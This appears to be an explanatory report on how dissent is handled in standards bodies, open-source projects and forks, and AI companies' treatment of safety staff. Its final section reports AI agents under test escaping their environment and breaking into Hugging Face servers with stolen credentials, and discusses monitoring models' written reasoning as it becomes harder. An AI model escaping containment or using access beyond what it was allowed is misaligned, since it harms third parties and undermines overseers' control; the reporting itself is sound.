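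So far no published result breaks ML-KEM or the curve it is usually paired with. Bernstein's side argued that a break could come as a surprise, and never claimed to know of one. The events of autumn 2026 make that argument easier to believe and modestly strengthen the case for a low-overhead backup. They have no bearing on whether the chairs were right to find consensus in April 2025, when nobody could have known about them.

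### Objecting to Europe's AI standards

JTC 21 is probably the AI standards body with the most at stake. It is the joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the AI Act. Once the European Commission accepts one of these standards, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the matching requirements. If the standard's test for a dangerous system is weak, companies could pass it and sell the system legally.

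An IETF participant needs only an email address to object. At JTC 21, national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR hold the votes. A researcher who thinks a test is inadequate usually has to join one of their committees, sometimes for a fee, and persuade it to raise the point. Anyone can also send comments through a national body during the enquiry, when the members circulate a draft and vote on it. EU law gives organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses a role in drafting and commenting, but they can't cast a national vote.

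A European standard normally goes through two votes. The first is the enquiry, after which the committee works through the comments and revises the draft. The national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025, with the AI standards far behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote and publish a standard if its enquiry succeeded. They also let small groups of experts already active in the committee finish the six most delayed drafts before the wider working groups saw them.

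They were under pressure because the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply in August 2026, and without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply. Small firms, which can't afford many lawyers, would probably have made the worst guesses. Most members also keep their main chance to object, because they send their technical comments during the enquiry.

The national bodies lose the power to reject the text that comes out of those comments. The committee still has to address an objection raised during the enquiry, but if it does so badly, they don't get another vote. The TLS group would have done something similar if it had published the ML-KEM draft as soon as Connolly revised it. Instead it held another last call, during which Kobeissi pointed out that the revised text still cited FIPS 203 for a limit he couldn't find there.

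## Authority and forks in open-source projects

Open-source programmers who lose an argument can copy the whole project, as its licence allows, and continue without the people who overruled them. The project's leaders can therefore reject any change, but they can't make contributors stay. A national standards body that dislikes a European AI standard has no comparable option, because it can't expect regulators to accept a replacement it writes itself.

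### Who can overrule an objection

Whoever creates a project on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source code, controls it by default, and most projects never change this. Linux still works much this way. Maintainers responsible for particular parts of the kernel do most of the reviewing, but Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, has the last word on what goes in. A programmer who thinks a maintainer is wrong can appeal to him.

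Founders can get tired of ruling on objections. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, had the final say over the language for more than 25 years. In 2018 he approved a new way of assigning values inside an expression, despite loud opposition from other developers, and then resigned as Python's leader. He wrote that he never again wanted to fight so hard for a proposal and find that so many people despised his decisions.

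In many projects, a few maintainers share control. Contributors send proposed changes as pull requests, which a maintainer can merge, reject or leave open. Leaving a request open takes no effort, and the contributor then has no decision to appeal. When maintainers reject a request, they seldom say that the code is wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 5,000 rejected pull requests that long-running forks had sent to popular projects. Only 17.3% involved any technical concern. Others duplicated existing work (24.6%), broke the project's rules for contributions (24.1%) or didn't fit the maintainers' plans (16.7%).

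Maintainers commented on 98.8% of the requests that didn't fit their plans. Those comments may not have addressed the contributors' reasons, though, and Zhu and colleagues' manual check covered a different part of their study.

Some projects elect their leaders. Python's core developers replaced van Rossum with an elected council of five, which can approve or reject any proposal. They can remove the council with a two-thirds vote of no confidence. Debian, a Linux-based operating system, elects a leader every year and also has an appointed technical committee. The committee can overrule an individual developer by a three-to-one majority, and the developers together can overrule the committee by two to one. Some people still leave. In 2014 the committee chose systemd as Debian's default start-up software on its chair's casting vote, and some opponents built a version of Debian without it, called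 Devuan.

The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of projects, gives a lone objector more power than any of these. Anyone with a binding vote in a project can veto a code change by voting −1, but the veto counts only if they give a technical reason, such as that the change opens a security hole. If someone challenges a veto in Hadoop, an Apache project, another voter can confirm that it is valid without agreeing with it. After that, the change stays out until the objector withdraws the veto. Apache thus lets the objector decide whether an objection has been answered, whereas a chair can decide this at the IETF.

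The veto has two large gaps. Ordinary users and new contributors don't have a veto, and a veto can only stop changes. A developer who thinks existing code is dangerous can't use a veto to make the project fix it. Apache also doesn't allow vetoes on releases, which need at least three votes in favour and more for than against, so one person can't block a release.

### From one leader to written rules

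Python and Debian are unusual in how carefully they wrote down who decides. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared the earliest and latest versions, from 2014 to 2022, of the governance files in which 637 GitHub projects set out their rules. Software sorted the rules by who they applied to and what they covered. On average, the number of kinds of role in a file rose from 3.5 to 4.0, and the number of kinds of action rose from 3.9 to 4.5. More than half of each increase disappeared once the researchers allowed for later files being longer.

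Rules about oversight bodies grew from 1.6% to 2.7% of all rules, while the share about project leaders didn't change measurably. Projects therefore seem to add committees around a leader more often than they replace the leader. The evidence is thin, because only 279 of the 637 projects had revised their files on more than one day. Noori and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied text, not behaviour. A file may give a council the right to overrule a founder even if no member would dare to do so.

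Rules about authority also tend to come late. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (Qiu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) traced 109 governance documents through 1,754 revisions at PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three projects that develop software for building neural networks. Instructions for submitting and reviewing code generally appeared first. Many of the rules about who holds which role and how people get those roles came later and changed less. Of 265 substantive changes to the rules, 120 refined an existing procedure.

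Someone with an objection in a young project can therefore look up how to format a pull request but perhaps not who can overrule the reviewer. Someone may still have that power. The governance document PyTorch published in 2019 described maintainers and decision procedures that were apparently already in place. Some small procedural rules help objectors more than a governance document would. For example, PyTorch expects a reviewer who has asked for changes to look again within 24 hours of the author making them.

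The best recent evidence on whether a reform works comes from data.table, a package for handling large tables in the programming language R. More than 1,000 other packages depend on it directly. One maintainer had reviewed nearly every proposed change, and the backlog had passed 120 pull requests. Contributors debated a new system in public from August to November 2023 and adopted it that December. The new system spread reviewing among several people and set out how to vote, escalate a conflict and register dissent.

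In *Governance Matters*, Oliveira, Amoakohene and colleagues (2026) compared roughly a year of activity on either side of the change. The backlog grew by about 2.5 requests a month before the change and shrank by about one a month after it. New contributors rose from around one a month to three. The average time to close a pull request fell from a peak of about 860 days to as little as four, but this exaggerates the improvement because a request opened in 2022 and closed in 2024 counts as taking about two years, while one opened in late 2024 could not have taken that long before the data ended.

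At the same time, a grant from the US National Science Foundation paid for outreach, and the project started mentoring and translation work. Any of these could have brought in contributors. Two of the five researchers also belong to the project.

Oliveira and colleagues' survey of 17 contributors is more relevant to dissent, and less encouraging. Asked whether decisions had become fairer, 12 chose the neutral answer and none disagreed. Nine thought the project now handled conflicts better. The few negative answers on conflict, and on whether the project considered people's opinions, came from people with more than three years in the project. Eight of the 17 had been there for less than a year, so they had no experience of the old system to compare with the new one. The reform probably got code reviewed faster, but it is still unknown whether an unpopular objection now gets a better hearing.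 Perhaps nobody had yet made one that tested the rules.

### What a fork has to copy

GitHub calls any personal copy of a project a fork, and most people make one only to prepare a pull request. Researchers call a fork that splits off from the original project a "hard fork". *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) counted a project as a fork only if it had a copy of the code, a new name, its own infrastructure (such as a website and mailing lists) and a separate group of developers.

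People who fork a project can easily take the code, because Git, the system most projects use to track changes, copies the entire history along with the current version. Bug reports and mailing-list archives are harder to move. The fork usually needs a new name, because somebody owns the trademark to the old one. According to *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), the owner may be a foundation or a non-profit, which can have quite different expectations from the people writing the code.

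When a project forks, contributors have to choose between the original and the fork. The fork's founders typically accept the changes that the original maintainers rejected and urge everyone to join them, as DeVault (2019) describes in *What is a fork, really, and how GitHub changed its meaning*. Some of the core team may join the fork, and occasional contributors end up divided between the two projects.

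Users are the hardest group to win over to a fork. In *An Empirical Investigation of Forks as Variants in npm*, Businge, Decan and colleagues examined 12,813 forked JavaScript packages and found that other software generally continued to depend on the original, although a few forks overtook it. Users have little reason to switch if the original still works, and many never hear about the fork.

Still, this is an easy way to leave by most standards. A fork starts with all of the original project's code, whereas researchers who leave an AI company to start a rival have to build their own model.

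Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, note that the threat of a fork alone can make leaders take up problems they would otherwise ignore. One maintainer told them that he answered reports promptly and tried to accept other people's changes, partly so that nobody would need a fork. This fits Hirschman's argument that voice (speaking up) carries more weight when exit (leaving) is possible.

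A threat to fork works only if it is believable, which depends on who would leave. Five people who write most of the code can worry a leader even if their objection is wrong, while a user with a better argument but no time to maintain a compiler can't. Forking therefore protects objections in proportion to the labour behind them, and an objection's merits matter only as far as they help to recruit that labour.

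### Counting forks

Robles and González-Barahona searched Wikipedia in August 2011 and found 220 forks. They took the reason for each one mainly from the fork's own website.

| Main reason for the fork | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60 | 27.3% |
| Original abandoned | 44 | 20.0% |
| Wish for a more community-driven project | 29 | 13.2% |
| Legal issues | 24 | 10.9% |
| Commercial strategy | 20 | 9.1% |
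| Differences within the team | 16 | 7.3% |
| Experiment | 5 | 2.3% |
| Not found | 22 | 10.0% |

About half of these forks were made for reasons that could involve a dispute over the software or how people ran the project. The researchers had trouble separating technical reasons from the others because a fork often had two or three reasons. For example, one group forked the chat program Pidgin because its developers refused to let users resize the box they typed in. That reason counts as technical, but the dispute was about more than the size of the box.

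Both projects survived in 43.6% of cases. Only the fork survived in 29.8%, mostly because the original was already dying when people forked it. Only the original survived in 13.8%. Zhou and colleagues later swapped these last two figures when quoting them. Neither project was still under development in 8.7% of cases, and seven forks (3.2%) merged back into the original.

Those figures make forking look safer than it is. A fork that fails within three months rarely gets into Wikipedia, so the sample leaves out many failures. Robles and González-Barahona checked their list against the top 300 Google results and found nothing missing, but search results also favour well-known projects. Information from a fork's own website also reflects the forkers' side of the quarrel.

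Zhou and colleagues wrote a program to find hard forks among the 47 million forks on GitHub, without using Wikipedia. The program looked for signs such as a changed name, a year of separate work or pull requests from outsiders. It found 15,306 hard forks, about one in 3,000. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes.

In slides on the study, Zhou and colleagues counted 779 pairs (5%) in which both projects stayed active for long. The paper gives 8.8%, which appears to include forks whose original had already stopped. Both figures are far below 43.6%. The fork outlasted a living original in 48% of cases and failed to in 41%, but outlasting it means little if both were hobby projects and one stopped a few months after the other. The sample also leaves out the quickest failures, because it includes only forks with at least three "stars", GitHub's equivalent of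 a like.

Zhou and colleagues also invited 242 maintainers to interviews, and 18 agreed. More than half had intended to contribute to the original project but gave up after its maintainers rejected their changes or didn't answer. One of them had tried to improve Baselines, OpenAI's collection of reinforcement-learning programs. His group filed reports and pull requests and heard almost nothing for two months, until their own version, which became Stable Baselines, began to attract users. This looks a lot like unintentional suppression, with the critics getting a reply only after they started their own version.

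In a newer and larger study, Zhu and colleagues examined 3,820 forks of popular projects, but they included only forks updated within the past year, so their sample can't show how many forks die. Some of the best-known recent forks began when a company changed a project's licence, including Valkey, which developers forked from the database Redis in 2024. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) describes such forks as rare and recent. They are seldom about a technical objection.

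### Four forks

One has to look at individual disputes, rather than the counts, to tell whether the people who left were right about the software. These four disputes ended quite differently.

| Projects | Objection | Blocked channel | Split | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC and EGCS | Good improvements weren't getting into the compiler | A small group developed it mostly in private | 1997 | EGCS became the official GCC in 1999 |
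| Node.js and io.js | Releases were too slow and a key component was out of date | One company owned the project and chose its leader | 2014 | They merged in 2015 |
| OpenSSL and LibreSSL | Neglected code was hiding dangerous bugs | Bug reports waited for years | 2014 | Both persist |
| Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash | A size limit would choke the network | Developers declined to raise it, and a forum removed posts promoting software that would | 2017 | Both persist, and Bitcoin is far larger |

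GCC is a compiler, which turns program text into instructions a processor can run. In the mid-1990s, a small group developed it for the Free Software Foundation and shared test versions only on a private list. Outsiders had written better support for C++, Fortran and new Intel processors, but much of that work waited years to be included. The maintainers had good reason to be cautious, because GCC had to work on dozens of kinds of computer and one bug in a compiler can break every program built with it.

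In August 1997, a group that included developers from Cygnus, a company selling support for GCC, combined several of the outside versions into EGCS. They worked in public under a steering committee. They kept signing their copyright over to the Free Software Foundation, which allowed it to take the work back in April 1999. Robles and González-Barahona attribute the fork to a wish for community-driven development, but they attribute its outcome to its technical superiority.

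The technical objection was right, because the improvements could go in without ruining the compiler, though the Linux kernel's developers kept recommending an older GCC for their own code for some time. The copyright paperwork also mattered. When Linux developers gave up their fork of the GNU C library, GNU couldn't merge their changes because it was unclear who had written them.

Node.js runs JavaScript on servers. The company Joyent owned the name and employed the lead developer. Version 0.10 came out in March 2013, and the next major version took almost two years. During that time, Node.js fell behind on updates to V8, the Google software that executes the JavaScript. Joyent worried about stability for the businesses relying on Node.js, and in October 2014 it set up an advisory board. Several of the most active contributors wanted more than an advisory role, so they announced a fork called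 io.js that December and released it in January with a newer V8.

Joyent then agreed to hand Node.js to a foundation, and the io.js team voted in May 2015 to join. Version 4.0, released that September, combined the two projects under an open technical committee like the one at io.js. People had mostly been arguing about who should decide when to release, and the merger mainly changed that. Hardly anybody had defended the old V8 on its merits, so the merger didn't prove anyone wrong about a design. The merged project also addressed Joyent's concern for stability by starting to offer versions with long-term support.

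In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a missing length check in the encryption library OpenSSL that let anyone on the Internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and keys. Developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, then read the rest of the code. They found that OpenSSL managed some of its own memory in a way that bypassed the operating system's protections, and that it still contained code for computers almost nobody used. Some bug reports had gone unanswered for years. The OpenBSD developers deleted about 90,000 lines in a week and called the result LibreSSL.

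OpenSSL's developers had ignored those reports for practical reasons, not out of arrogance. The project had roughly one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, and some of the old systems still had users. After Heartbleed, large technology companies paid for more developers. OpenSSL later dropped many of the old platforms and its private pools of memory, which largely vindicates the objection. However, the critics had not foreseen Heartbleed. They had shipped the flawed version in OpenBSD themselves, and it isn't clear that OpenBSD's protections would have stopped the attack.

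Bitcoin's dispute was about arithmetic and power. The network adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes, and until 2017 a block could hold one megabyte. If a transaction takes 400 bytes, the limit is

1,000,000 ÷ 400 ÷ 600 ≈ 4 transactions per second

for the whole world. Gavin Andresen, a former lead developer, and Mike Hearn wanted larger blocks. Most of the active developers resisted. Larger blocks cost more to check and store, so fewer people could afford to verify the currency for themselves, and changing the limit without near-universal agreement could split it in two.

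In August 2015, Andresen and Hearn released Bitcoin XT, a version that would allow eight-megabyte blocks once enough miners supported them. The lead moderator of r/Bitcoin, then the main Bitcoin forum on Reddit, ruled that promoting it was off topic. He reasoned that software designed to break Bitcoin's rules without general agreement was a different currency, and he told people who couldn't accept this to leave. Many moved to a rival forum, r/btc, and the two sides then mostly stopped talking to each other. No one can say whether the currency would have split anyway, because the developers had their own technical reasons for refusing larger blocks.

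Bitcoin split in August 2017. It adopted SegWit, which increased capacity by less than the dissenters wanted, and they launched Bitcoin Cash with an eight-megabyte block limit. The fork copied the ledger as well as the code, so everyone who held bitcoins got an equal number of the new coins. By 2020, each new coin was worth only a few percent of a bitcoin.

Events haven't settled who was right. The average fee for a Bitcoin transaction briefly passed $50 in December 2017, a sign of roughly the kind of congestion that Andresen's side had predicted. But Bitcoin Cash had so few users that its blocks stayed mostly empty, which left untested the developers' main fear, that large, full blocks would push out small operators. Bitcoin's way of making decisions didn't change much.

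According to *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026), forking clarifies disagreements because anyone can compare the two versions, but it doesn't resolve them. EGCS fits this well, since anyone could run both compilers on the same program and see which produced faster code. Comparing two currencies reveals much less about block size, because one has most of the users and the famous name.

### What forks cost

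Forks often duplicate work. The 3D-printer software Marlin fixed a fault two years after its fork Ultimaker had. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, the most common reason for rejecting a change was that somebody else had already made it. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner found in *What the Fork* that projects differ in how much work is duplicated, so the waste isn't inevitable.

Forks do the most serious harm when they miss security fixes, because the people at risk usually don't know that their software is a fork. In 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in a family of programs for unpacking archives, which could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The most widely used of these programs, tokio-tar, was a fork that its maintainers had quietly abandoned. Another fork had a fix, but users had to notice the problem and switch to that fork.

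Zhu and colleagues checked 153 cases in which their software had flagged one project in a family as seeming to lack a security-related change made by another. In 83 of them, the project still looked vulnerable. Because the software had selected likely gaps, this doesn't show that half of all forks are insecure. Forks that adopt fixes usually do so quickly. Half of the changes that Zhu and colleagues followed reached the last fork to adopt them within about three days of being written, but a tenth took more than 50 days.

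Bad feeling between a project and its fork makes it harder to coordinate on security flaws. In June 2014, the OpenSSL team gave several other projects advance warning of a new set of flaws. LibreSSL, OpenBSD's fork of OpenSSL, wasn't among them, and OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, accused the team of deliberately withholding the information. The warning had gone out on a private list that OpenBSD hadn't joined. Whoever was to blame, LibreSSL shared much of OpenSSL's code and learned about the flaws no earlier than attackers did.

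Dividing users between a project and its fork causes smaller problems. Programmers who want their software to work with both OpenSSL and LibreSSL have to test it with each and work around the differences. Python's developers stopped doing this in 2021, and several Linux distributions that had adopted LibreSSL have gone back to OpenSSL. Some of the maintainers Zhou and colleagues interviewed worried about this kind of confusion, though mostly as a hypothetical problem. They generally had a much better opinion of forks than programmers did in the 1990s, when people saw forking as a last resort.

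All of these drawbacks depend on how long the split lasts. EGCS and GCC duplicated each other's work for less than two years, and GCC's users got a better compiler at the end. Somebody has to check every flaw in the code shared by OpenSSL and LibreSSL twice for as long as both projects exist. The fork may still have been worthwhile, since it put public pressure on OpenSSL when it badly needed to improve. But the industry, embarrassed by Heartbleed, started paying for developers anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fork.

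## How AI companies treat objections from their own safety staff

A safety researcher who loses an argument at an AI company can't copy the project and continue it independently, as the io.js developers did, because the company owns the model, the computers that run it and usually the evidence, such as a failed test or an alarming log. Outsiders tend to hear about the argument only after someone has resigned or lost their job.

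### What the employer controls

Staff at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements that cover most of what they see at work. The companies need these agreements because the design of a leading model can be worth billions of dollars to a rival. But the agreements also cover tests showing that a design is unsafe. An employee who wants an outside expert to check her concern may have to reveal information she has promised to keep secret.

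Companies also control what their researchers can access and publish. A researcher who loses access to a model can no longer test her claims about it, and her managers can refuse to let her publish what she already knows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

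A company can weaken a group of objectors by reassigning them or giving them fewer resources, without overruling anyone. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In early 2026 it also broke up its mission alignment team and gave the seven employees other jobs, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Companies also reorganise for ordinary reasons, and a safety researcher may have more influence on a product team than in a separate department, so it's hard for outsiders to tell whether a reorganisation was meant to weaken objectors.

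Finally, the company can dismiss people. California employers generally don't have to give a reason, as long as the real one is lawful. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes an early case, OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak, and he believed the memo had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to it.

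### Silence as a condition of equity

Much of the pay at these companies is equity, which staff can often sell only when the company arranges a sale. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or mention the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

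Kokotajlo refused. His equity was worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what his family owned. The engineer with the flawed protocol, described earlier, would speak if she valued a stranger's dollar at one twenty-thousandth of her own. If speaking cost her $1.7 million instead of $500, for the same 10% chance of saving the public $100 million, the required value would be

1,700,000 ÷ (0.1 × 100,000,000) = 0.17

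or 17 cents for each dollar. Hardly anyone is that generous to strangers, so a clause like OpenAI's could silence people whom ordinary awkwardness would not.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed to learn that its documents allowed this. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his stake. The company also released former employees from the promise unless both sides had made it.

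That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained promises similar to those in OpenAI's, though Anthropic had not tied them to equity. He told the people who had signed that they were free to disclose that they had signed and to raise safety concerns.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated at all. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

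1. The company will not use contracts to stop criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

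OpenAI had already dropped most of what the first principle forbids, and it pointed out that it ran an anonymous hotline. The fourth principle is far more demanding for a company. It lets employees judge when the other channels have failed, and one who judges badly could publish a security flaw or a valuable design without good reason. Without some version of it, though, a company can keep a warning from reaching the public by never acting on it.

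### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a position paper about monitoring AI models through their written reasoning. Many models write out their thoughts before they act, so people or software can check those thoughts for signs of trouble. The three believed that this monitoring was getting harder, and that companies relying on it should not adopt designs that make it harder still.

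Two of them also worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning less visible. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and tried to trace it. Its security staff called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked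 to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI found their chats with him used disappearing messages.

OpenAI said publicly that it fired the three researchers because they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and so breached its trust. The company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and denied any retaliation. A spokesperson also told TechCrunch of a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside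 evaluation group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

The company had reason to worry about its secrets that autumn. Weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Even if its employees mean well, a company can't easily let several thousand people each decide privately which parts of an unreleased design are safe to discuss.

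On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They denied being the source for The Information and said that the article had harmed their own efforts, because they were trying to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each of them had a separate account of what had happened:

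| Researcher | Reason the researcher gave for the dismissal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she had asked IT to remove it, and she reported the mistake within minutes |
| Balesni | "Speaking too much to third-party safety organisations" | Board members and executives knew of the work, he kept his managers informed, and he removed sensitive details first |

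Korbak said that OpenAI gave him the reason for his dismissal only verbally, in a meeting with its head of safety, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, notes that the company never publicly linked the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The letter doesn't mention Signal or Greenblatt. The Journal published its account of the phone checks about two weeks later, and the researchers have since said that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. That differs slightly from Balesni's statement that he removed sensitive details before sharing materials. Both can be true, but only if he and OpenAI would have agreed on which details were sensitive. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI had disagreed about much the same thing two years before.

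### The claim of a chilling effect

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals had made former coworkers "afraid to speak". They argued that if people are now fired for conduct that was normal last month, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Wang said that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, "without being told why".

This could happen even if OpenAI was right about all three, because a false story can keep people silent as well as a true one can. A researcher who doesn't know what Korbak said to METR can't work out how to avoid repeating it, so the safest course is to say less to METR.

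OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing anyone's case by publishing clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, as the letter asked. The letter also asked it to keep its promise to place independent auditors inside the company, and to keep its models' reasoning readable. OpenAI agreed with these recommendations in its memo. Both sides therefore say that companies should preserve their ability to monitor models, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke rules while promoting that view.

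No one has shown how large the chilling effect is. The three people who described it had already left their jobs and had a stake in the claim. An anonymous staff survey would be more useful for measuring the effect than a count of reported concerns.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI has not disclosed which information the three allegedly mishandled or which rules they broke. Its silence doesn't prove much, because describing a secret in detail would reveal it, and employers rarely discuss individual cases when a lawsuit is possible. But without those details, readers can't verify the claim of "misconduct".

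The Signal messages are unlikely to settle the matter. Someone leaking a design would probably turn on disappearing messages, but so would many security-conscious people with nothing to hide. Unless somebody kept a copy, any messages that have disappeared can't be used as evidence for or against the researchers.

The main question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who had done the same things but never campaigned about safety. All three dismissed employees had posted publicly in September about safety or about slowing AI development. To find out, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who talked freely to METR, opened the wrong email or used Signal with outsiders. The rule would look like a pretext if many of them kept their jobs, but OpenAI's account would look much more credible if it had also dismissed employees who were less vocal about safety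 for the same conduct.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent a letter about this on 29 October with 11 sets of questions, and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else after they raised safety concerns or spoke to safety groups. Letters like this are requests, so a company can answer selectively.

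According to Constantin, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned OpenAI executives months before the Hugging Face breach. The employees said the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. That may have been a sincere judgement about priorities, but they apparently didn't address whether the monitoring was adequate. OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

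### Objectors who weren't punished

Other employees criticised their companies in stronger language that year and kept their jobs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 7 September. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to do it.

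Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior people at Anthropic then publicly backed parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence (making sure it does what people want) and was not clearly on track to develop such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

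Anthropic's willingness to let managers say this about its own product is weaker evidence of tolerance than it looks, though few industries would allow it. Anthropic has always said that AI may be catastrophic, and gives this as a reason for careful people to be at the front of the field, so Hubinger and Marks didn't contradict its main argument. As far as anyone has reported, they also gave away no secrets. A harder test would be an employee publicly saying that a particular Anthropic model is unsafe to release and giving the test results.

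In July 2026, before Coxon spoke up, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. This was probably the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which 394 OpenAI employees signed. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to the October letter.

Signing a petition is safer when many others sign it too. In the example of the ten engineers, each extra objector lowered the risk for the next, and a manager who wanted to punish 394 signatories would have to lose a good part of the research staff. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to punish them. This counts somewhat in its favour, because it suggests that publicly asking for a slowdown was not enough to get someone dismissed. But petitions also make general requests. People can sign one without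 revealing a confidential test, and executives can agree with it without changing any particular plan.

The companies responded, at least partly. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access like that of employees. By late October, according to the House letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Yet OpenAI had told reporters that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

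One can't separate the petition's influence from that of the incidents. A company whose agents have just broken into another company has to investigate, even if its staff haven't signed anything. The petition may have made it easier for executives to pause by showing them that many of the employees they most wanted to keep would welcome it. Testing this would require a case in which staff asked for a slowdown when nothing had recently gone wrong.

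### Too busy to object

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and says he led the writing of the safety reports published with its major products. He resigned around the time of the October dismissals and explained why in The Atlantic. No one has reported a link between his resignation and the dismissals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes much of his argument from TechCrunch's account.

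Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment: releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

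OpenAI can easily check part of what Robinson said, since it knows what its staff did before. His comparison with aviation is more debatable. Airlines learned many of their precautions from crashes, and a defender of iterative deployment would say that early releases let a company learn from small failures while the systems are still weak. That defence is weaker when the systems are stronger, which was Robinson's point. OpenAI answered that it holds back models or pauses training when it needs to, and that it was strengthening security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

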